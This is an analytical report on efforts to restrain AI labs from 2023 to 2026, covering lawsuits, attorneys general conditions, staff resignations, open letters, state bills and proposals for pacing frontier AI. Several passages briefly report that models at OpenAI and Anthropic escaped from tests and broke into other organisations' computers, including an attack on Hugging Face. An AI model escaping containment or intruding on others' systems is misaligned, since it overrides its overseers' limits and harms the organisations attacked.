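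The defeat did not end Musk's legal fight with OpenAI either. Two of his companies had sued it separately in Texas in 2025, alleging that it conspired with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026, and a jury in Fort Worth will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. A failed plotter usually loses the means to carry on, but Musk is the richest person in the world and can keep paying lawyers.

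The trial did hurt Altman. Witnesses, several of them his former colleagues, described him under oath as deceptive, and newspapers around the world reported it. Twelve former OpenAI employees had already told the court in a 2025 brief that he had lied to staff about agreements barring them from criticising the company after they left. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, an uncomfortable figure for the president of a company that began as a charity. Jeremy Kahn, a Fortune journalist, had long assumed that the lawsuit itself was "the whole point", whether or not Musk won.

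The trial also reflected badly on Musk, who admitted on the stand that xAI had partly used OpenAI's models to train its own. Semafor's technology editor concluded that "everybody lost", because the embarrassing emails, texts and diary entries fed public anger at the whole industry.

This damage has not visibly reduced Altman's control of OpenAI. He remained chief executive, and the directors who could dismiss him had heard most of the accusations before. The lawsuit seems to have simply failed in its main aim, though it produced useful sworn evidence, and the case for calling it a backfire is weak.

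### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's charity, got more from the company without trying to remove anyone. OpenAI had planned a restructuring that would have ended the charity's control over the business. In May 2025 it dropped that part of the plan, saying it had listened to civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

That October, both attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring to proceed on conditions. The charity kept its power over the commercial company's board, whose directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. The charity's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not sit on the commercial board. OpenAI also agreed to give the attorneys general advance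 notice of major changes to its governance.

OpenAI's charity ended up weaker than it had been in 2023, because the cap on investors' profits was gone, but stronger than it would have been under OpenAI's original plan. Whether this counts as a success depends on the comparison, and the original plan is the better guide to what would have happened if the attorneys general had done nothing.

Musk may deserve a little of the credit. His lawsuit was under way throughout the negotiations, and both it and the open letter from legal experts and former employees kept attention on the promises OpenAI had made as a charity. But California's attorney general declined to join the case in April 2025, and the judge had called Musk's claim of irreparable harm a stretch when he tried to block the restructuring. The officials had more direct leverage, because OpenAI wanted to restructure and they could have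 gone to court to stop it.

Altman could also accept the conditions of October 2025 and keep his job. The board's vote and Musk's lawsuit both threatened to remove him, which gave him and his allies reason to fight as hard as they could. The conditions gave OpenAI's staff nothing to revolt against. But the conditions depend on the safety committee's members being willing to use its power, and those members answer to a charity whose board includes Altman.

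## Resignations and refusals by staff

OpenAI's employees brought Altman back in November 2023 by threatening to leave. Employees who want a lab to slow down or refuse certain kinds of work can make the same threat, and many have carried it out. Their power depends on how much the company needs them and how many colleagues might follow.

### Hirschman on leaving and protesting

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described the choice these employees face. When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and protest, which he called voice.

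Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railways stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries, even over long distances. He concluded that the competition had made things worse. The customers who minded bad service most, and who would otherwise have complained until something changed, had switched to lorries. The state covered the railways' losses, so managers could do without those customers.

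Resignations can weaken opposition inside a company. Suppose a safety team of 30 includes 10 people who would object loudly to a risky release. If 14 members leave, eight of them objectors, the team loses about half its staff but four-fifths of its objectors, whose share of the team falls from a third to an eighth.

But the possibility of exit also gives voice much of its force, because managers can ignore complaints from people who have nowhere else to go. A protest is strongest when the protesters could easily leave but have not yet done so. Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is the attachment that makes people protest before they leave.

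Some harms also affect people who leave, so a researcher who resigns because AI might kill everyone is no safer afterwards. For people in that position, Hirschman argued, the real choice is between protesting from inside and from outside. He also observed that officials who believe a bad policy would be even worse without them can always find an excuse to put off resigning, and that the excuse seems better as the policy gets worse.

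### Project Maven and substitution

A refusal achieves less when someone else is willing to do the work instead. Such replacement is called substitution, and the best-known example in AI is Google's experience with the American military.

The Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to automatically pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Most of Google's staff learned only in early 2018 that their company was helping. Several thousand signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

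The protesters had leverage because Google was competing hard for machine-learning researchers. The contract was small for Google, although leaked emails showed its sales staff hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

But the Defense Department found other suppliers. Palantir, a data-analysis company that had long sought military work, took over a central part of Maven, and Amazon and Microsoft won subcontracts. In 2024 Palantir received a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven system, and a year later the department raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote the company's explanation for the change, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

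The protest therefore succeeded against Google for almost seven years but did not stop the military use of AI. The Defense Department would very probably have expanded Maven with Google's help too, perhaps even faster, so the project's growth does not show that the protest backfired. But the work moved to a company whose employees were much less likely to object, so the protest probably reduced the chance of later internal resistance.

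Substitution also limits what one person can achieve by resigning. Suppose a researcher does work worth 100 units a year to a lab, and the lab takes three months to hire a replacement whose work is worth 90 units a year. The researcher gives up the whole job, but the lab loses only 32.5 units in the first year (25 while the job is empty and 7.5 afterwards) and 10 a year after that. If the replacement is also keener on risky projects, the lab may become less careful.

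### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI. When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it publicly promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both resigned within hours of each other in mid-May 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

Sutskever left on polite terms. Leike published his reasons a few days later. He wrote that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mowshowitz, who collected the statements, noted that the two resignations came a day after OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, and soon after several other safety staff had left.

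Altman publicly conceded that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he and Brockman then wrote in a joint note that making a new technology safe for the first time was not easy. By then OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, had left OpenAI in April, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He also refused to sign the company's exit agreement, which mattered more than his stated reasons for leaving.

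The agreement barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or disclosing that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo believed refusing would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation.

Altman replied the next day that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents containing the threat, some with his signature. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo kept his shares after all.

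Thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, signed an open letter in June, six of them anonymously. According to The Verge, they asked AI companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism, to let staff raise concerns publicly, to set up an anonymous way to report problems, and not to retaliate. The next month, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's confidentiality terms still kept staff from airing safety concerns (Improve the News, *OpenAI Whistleblowers Allege NDAs Prevent Airing of Safety Concerns*).

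### What the critics lost inside OpenAI and gained outside it

By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, reducing their number from about 30 to about 16, according to Kokotajlo's estimate in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Some of those who left had been among the company's most determined critics, as Hirschman would have predicted.

OpenAI had little trouble hiring. Fortune reported that hundreds of people had joined since the launch of ChatGPT, often from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier recruits had come from AI research or the safety community. In June 2024 Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that jobs there were still highly sought after and that most employees seemed content. New product managers could not do Leike's research, but they increased the number of employees who cared mainly about the next release.

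It is less certain how much influence the critics gave up. Leike had a senior post, a team and a public promise of computing power, but by his account he still could not get what he needed. If he was right, staying would have preserved some useful research but probably would not have slowed the company much. He joined Anthropic later that month and continued similar work there, so the field kept his skills even though OpenAI's safety effort lost them.

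Outside OpenAI, the main gain was greater freedom to speak. Ending the ban on criticism benefited former employees and anyone who might leave later, and it made it easier for those who had left to help courts and journalists examine the company. Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress that US Vice President JD Vance said he had read.

OpenAI may also have made one lasting internal change in response. Two weeks after the resignations, it created a safety and security committee that included Altman. He left the committee that September and Zico Kolter became its chair. It now has the power to hold back a model. The timing is consistent with a response to the resignations, but OpenAI was also preparing to train a new model and had other reasons to reassure the public.

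Piper's reporting and Kokotajlo's refusal forced the quickest concession. There were documents as evidence, the demand was narrow, and OpenAI could not easily defend its threat in public or to people it hoped to recruit. The company had to give up very little computing power or revenue to meet the demand. Leike complained about the company's priorities, and acting on his complaint would have meant giving up a great deal of both.

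### Warnings in 2026 and Coxon's resignation

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, quit to study poetry and warned that "the world is in peril". The same week, a researcher resigned from OpenAI over plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could be used to manipulate people, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. News also emerged that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who had opposed releasing AI erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

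Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic seven months later reached far more people. He announced it on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, California time. Part of his thread, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), is stamped 12:04 am on 9 September, which was 9:04 pm on 8 September in California if the stamp is in New York time. Two early accounts, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, and Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, wrongly give the day as Monday.

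Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In a Wall Street Journal interview carried by To Vima, he said he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Once there, he came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at many tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

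He had already tried voice. He had signed the July statement on pacing AI development, as had Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

His first post accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said executives softened their language in the press but expressed fear in private. According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, which reproduced most of the thread, he was optimistic about agreements between American labs but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by urging researchers still at the labs to call for different conditions.

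Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same night that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His colleague Samuel Marks, who said he was speaking for himself and not for the company, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

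Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Five days later, his first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Leike's equivalent post had drawn about 6 million and Sharma's about 1 million. X counts views rather than people, so these figures overstate the audience for all three.

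Politicians responded quickly to the warning. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called it "scary as hell", and a British Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. The week before, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry two days after Coxon's thread, but it concerned the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

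It is unclear how far Coxon changed public opinion. Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll, taken between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% of American voters already thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Common Dreams reported that 68% of likely voters supported the Sanders and Casar bill in a survey published the day after Coxon resigned, but the pollsters had probably asked most or all of their questions before he posted. These polls suggest that many people already shared Coxon's fear but paid little attention to it, and they cannot measure how many changed their priorities because of him.

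### Why Coxon's warning travelled so much further

Coxon's rank does not explain the attention he drew. He was a junior figure compared with Leike or Sutskever, and had been at Anthropic for only four months. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about much the same danger. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts at least four earlier exits or mass statements with a similar message.

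The blogger paddo gives most weight to the agreement of colleagues who stayed in their jobs. One person's resignation may reflect a grudge or an unusually anxious temperament, but these explanations are much less plausible when the head of the relevant research team stays and says the account is correct. Newton put the views of Hubinger's reply at 41 million, at a time when Coxon's post had 159 million, so many people who saw the warning probably never saw the reply itself, although news reports spread its contents much further.

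Hubinger's reply, which paddo calls a "disclosure", revealed little that a careful reader could not already have known. Newton, citing The Washington Post, points out that Hubinger had been giving similar warnings in public for years, including in a 2022 talk. In 2022, though, Anthropic had no product that the public used, and by September 2026 it was preparing one of the largest stock-market listings in history.

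The events of the summer also gave people a reason to listen. Models at both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes nationwide protests against AI data centres in July. Lichtenberg cites polling that first found majority opposition to data centres in February and March, around when Sharma resigned. In 2024 Leike had no comparable incident to point to, and few people were protesting against data centres.

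Coxon's wording was also easier for outsiders to understand. Leike complained about "safety culture and processes", which sounds like an argument about management. Sharma did not say in his most quoted line who or what was putting the world in peril. Coxon named two companies, said what he thought might happen and gave a rough date.

He had prepared the announcement, too. According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before his thread, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within the next 15 minutes. Critics took this as a sign of an organised campaign. Agreeing with a newspaper on when to publish is ordinary practice. It helped the story spread at first, but it cannot account for nearly all of the 169 million views.

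He could also answer the accusation of hype better than most insiders, because he had given up money to speak, as Kokotajlo had been willing to do in 2024. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic employees earn their first shares after six months and that he left two months before then. He still held shares in OpenAI, however. In the same interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, which weakens his charge that the company was irresponsible. He said he was worried about what the pressure to race would do in future.

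Some of the difference may have been luck. Lichtenberg draws on work by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, and so more people repeat it. False claims can spread this way as easily as true ones. As in Granovetter's model of thresholds, a few early replies can determine whether a warning reaches a million people or a hundred million, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more likely to be right than Leike or Hinton.

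The summer's incidents and the colleagues' support seem the strongest of these explanations. Neither existed on anything like this scale in 2024, and both made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee. How much Hubinger's reply added is a guess, because we can't know what would have happened in September 2026 without it.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon had not said what people should do. That is a little unfair, since Coxon mentioned agreements between labs and a temporary ban, and asked researchers to speak up. But he suggested very little for anyone else to do.

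### Whether the companies changed course

OpenAI and Anthropic took several precautions before Coxon's thread, so these were not responses to it. Huamani reported that both companies had paused some evaluations over the summer after their models escaped. Nolan reported that they had also taken steps to pause training during their investigations. But on 28 August OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model, and no report suggests that it stopped this training after Coxon's thread.

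Two announcements came the day after Coxon resigned, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic said it had hired the research organisation METR to investigate its incidents, and Paul Christiano joined the board and safety committee of OpenAI, where he once led alignment research. Companies can hardly arrange such things in a day, so Coxon's resignation probably caused neither.

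The later evidence is more open to interpretation. Around the end of September, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra because it had failed the company's own safety tests, and Anthropic's six-week postponement followed in November. Public alarm may have made both decisions easier to defend to investors, but the failed tests and Anthropic's security work were sufficient reasons on their own. Neither company adopted the temporary ban that Coxon had raised. Amodei and other chief executives agreed with him much more about the danger than about this remedy.

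David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned less than a month after Coxon and found little improvement. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarised his essay in The Atlantic, which argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that this no longer worked for such capable systems. He wanted labs to learn from nuclear power stations, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

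Employees who stayed could also lose their jobs. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, but they told Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, that it had punished them for being outspoken about safety. They also warned that other safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded to that claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, and colleagues who don't know either may still decide to keep quiet.

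The Financial Times reported in 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, as part of a reorganisation before its stock-market listing. OpenAI denied this and said it had made only one leadership change, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*. If the newspaper was right, safety staff had lost another team inside the company without resigning.

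| Case | What staff objected to | What the company did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Military use of its AI | Left Project Maven, then dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025 |
| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Too little attention and computing power for safety | Dissolved his team and later created a safety committee |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI's likely conduct around AGI, and a ban on criticism | Released most former staff from the ban |
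| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | A world "in peril" | No change that can be traced to him |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | A race to self-improving AI | Took further precautions, mostly with other causes |
| Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Too little care between launches | Listed safety measures it was taking |

The companies made their clearest concessions when employees asked for one specific thing that their employer could do without. Coxon got far more attention than any of the others, but he asked for a change that no single lab could make without falling behind.

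Coxon's departure also did less harm to safety than Leike's because of the job he held. He had been helping to make models more capable, so his leaving took a little labour away from that work, at least until Anthropic replaced him. When Leike left, OpenAI lost the head of a safety team. A resignation in protest is most likely to backfire when the person leaving had been holding a project back.

Some critics believed that Coxon's warning helped Anthropic by advertising the power of its models. Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's reply, weeks before the company's stock-market listing, as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". But Anthropic was seeking a $2 trillion valuation before Coxon resigned, and its fast-growing revenue explains investors' enthusiasm much better than a researcher's fear of extinction does.

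## Public calls to slow down

Coxon left Anthropic believing that no lab could safely slow down by itself. Open letters and public essays try to address this by asking all labs to slow down together or asking governments to make them. These calls have no legal force, so their effect depends on who responds, and sometimes opponents respond most energetically.

### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The open letter asked all labs to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable", and that governments should impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety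 rules, which outsiders would audit.

The letter's reasons ranged from online propaganda and job losses to the loss of control over civilisation. Its signatories also objected that unelected technology leaders were making these decisions for everyone else.

More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the time it became widely known, and the total later passed 30,000. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists; Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple; and Elon Musk, who founded xAI that spring. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. The institute at first checked names poorly, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had to say publicly that he had not signed.

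No leading lab announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI may have met the letter's literal request for a while without changing its plans. Google merged its two AI laboratories that month. In May it announced that it was training Gemini, which it launched in December as a competitor to GPT-4. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July, and in September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

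For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked early signatories of the letter about their motives. Most of those who replied did not expect the labs to pause, and relatively few were mainly afraid that AI would wipe out humanity. Many were alarmed by how fast Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were competing and wanted to draw attention to it. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, so their answers can't be generalized to all 30,000 signatories. Still, the answers suggest that judging the letter only by whether the labs stopped would miss what some of its supporters were trying to achieve.

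### Did the letter help the labs?

Some critics complained that the letter advertised the products it warned about. It had cited research by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the harms of language models, but the four objected that its talk of powerful digital minds fed the hype. They also said the letter distracted people from harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

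The AI boom was under way before anyone signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that January, and ChatGPT was already one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever. The letter would still have backfired if it had convinced investors that anything so dangerous must also be valuable, but the case for this would be stronger if someone could name an investor or customer whom the letter won over.

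The claim that the letter made its signatories look foolish is stronger. Musk called for a pause while setting up a competitor, which made it easy to dismiss the appeal as a trick to catch up. The timing was also questionable. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compared studying them for safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is awkward for a lab to make, since labs built the stronger models that now make a slowdown seem worthwhile to him. But it explains how someone could reject the letter in 2023 and support a slowdown three years later without being inconsistent.

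The best evidence that the letter did some good comes from the European Parliament. In April 2023 about a dozen members working on the EU's AI Act published a reply. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed the technology needed urgent political attention, and they asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to convene a summit. In June the Parliament adopted a version of the act with new duties for companies that make general-purpose models.

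In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and in November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. The letter was only one of several possible causes of these actions. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject on its own, and in May hundreds of scientists and executives, including Altman and Amodei, had signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

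The letter failed to stop training, but it probably brought forward a political debate that would have begun within a year or so anyway.

### California's SB 1047 and the industry's response

A company can ignore a public letter, but it has to fight a bill or obey it once it becomes law. When opponents organise against a threat to their interests, sociologists call it counter-mobilisation. The clearest example in AI followed a 2024 California bill.

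California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued if a breach caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

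OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress. They argued that it would drive companies out of the state, discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to use and modify, and take over the federal government's role. Wiener softened the bill in August. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, Musk supported it, and more than 100 current and former employees of the labs urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

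Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, so it could miss dangerous smaller models and give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice. Their report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener based a narrower bill on it. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto.

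| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Required, and published |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

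Meanwhile, opponents of state regulation had turned to the federal government. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who shared their views. Meta set up its own funds. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

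Wiener's SB 1047, a bill to restrain a few labs, failed, and its opponents ended up better funded and better organised than before. But the bill is only loosely linked to the money, so this is weak evidence of a backfire. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills on AI in 2025, which gave the industry enough reason to organise even without SB 1047. Some of the same investors had also recently spent heavily on elections to defend cryptocurrency, so they already had a model to copy.

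Supporters of regulation also organised, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on their side in February 2026. According to Transformer's analysis of the November elections, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the industry's funds did poorly, groups that favoured safety rules did well, and strong federal legislation became much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. It also found that AI decided few races, so the results are better evidence that the funds failed to punish their opponents than that voters demanded regulation.

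SB 1047 is therefore closer to a defeat that helped later. The same legislator wrote SB 53, and the same governor signed it. SB 53 now binds every frontier lab in California and covers much of the same subject matter, but without SB 1047's strongest requirements. If the first bill had been as modest as SB 53, it might have become law a year sooner, or industry might have weakened it until nothing was left.

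### "Pacing the Frontier"

The 2023 letter came mostly from people outside the leading labs. Employees of those labs published the next big appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked another company's systems.

The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, along with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google AI safety head Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

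The AI company employees who endorsed the new letter were asking for much less than the signatories of 2023 had. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, because society "may need the option to buy time", but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, blurred this distinction by saying that the employees had urged the government to slow development, directly above a quotation in which they asked for tools.

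The letter was easy to sign because its request was modest. No company had to give up a model or a customer, and Google and Meta could let their scientists sign without taking a position. But it was still useful to learn who agreed. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later started the lab Thinking Machines, commented beside his signature that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. Many researchers may have privately favoured a slowdown while assuming that their colleagues at other labs did not, and a list of names quickly corrects that assumption. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

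### Amodei's essay and the replies from Washington

Amodei went further on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He wrote that labs must improve their models more slowly, citing the OpenAI incident and how drastically progress had accelerated since about the summer. He thought an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, the democracies would seek an arrangement with authoritarian states such as China. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

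Musk and Altman said the same day that they shared his concerns, and Hassabis soon endorsed the idea. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman also said OpenAI would not go public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing as Trump insists he's not downplaying* (2026) reported that he said the next evening that the labs did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to begin.

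On Sunday Trump told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were behind them, and on Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His main concern was beating China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also warned that rushed regulation would lose the race. But Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, cited the chief executives' words in calling for urgent action to slow development.

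David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, replied that if their unreleased models were that frightening, the labs should "go ahead" and slow down. He told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected them of a selfish motive, since a lab whose product enabled a devastating cyberattack would face enormous claims for damages.

Sacks had a point, since no law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to train a more capable model next year, and Altman's statement partly conceded this. But Sacks did not address the reason both men had given for wanting an agreement: a lab that slows down alone may give the lead to a less careful one. His remark about liability also fits poorly with the rest of his argument. If the threat of lawsuits were already enough to make labs careful, they would have been slowing down without publicly calling for an agreement.

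Vice President JD Vance was suspicious because the request seemed so unusual. He said he was concerned about AI, but that so many labs "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that significant legislation was unlikely before a major incident. Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI's growth, then announced six AI companies' voluntary safety accord and praised their "tremendous self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

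Amodei could fairly claim some progress. He later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his first one, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Within three weeks of the essay, a hostile administration had accepted some of his ideas about checking what labs do, but none about limiting their pace.

### The search for a measurable limit

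By November the debate had moved from whether to slow down to what a limit would look like. In his second essay, Amodei outlined a federal law that would let the government block risky training. The law would also make a lab wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent a loop in which each model builds a better one before anyone understands the previous one.

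Mowshowitz supports pacing, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he complained that Amodei's essay opens by asserting, without really arguing for it, that everything will turn out well if people do their jobs properly. The assertion matters because a wait of two or three months is worth much more if researchers know how to use it.

OpenAI's proposal concerned the abilities of the models themselves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that labs compare their progress by how well their models predict text. During pretraining, a model reads a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its loss is

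L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

Labs could then adopt "common limits", each promising not to go below a certain loss until it reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman backed the idea and wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

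To start the proposed comparison, Pachocki published OpenAI's own record since GPT-3.5, even though this showed competitors where the company stood. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI and called on Anthropic to do the same, which it did four days later.

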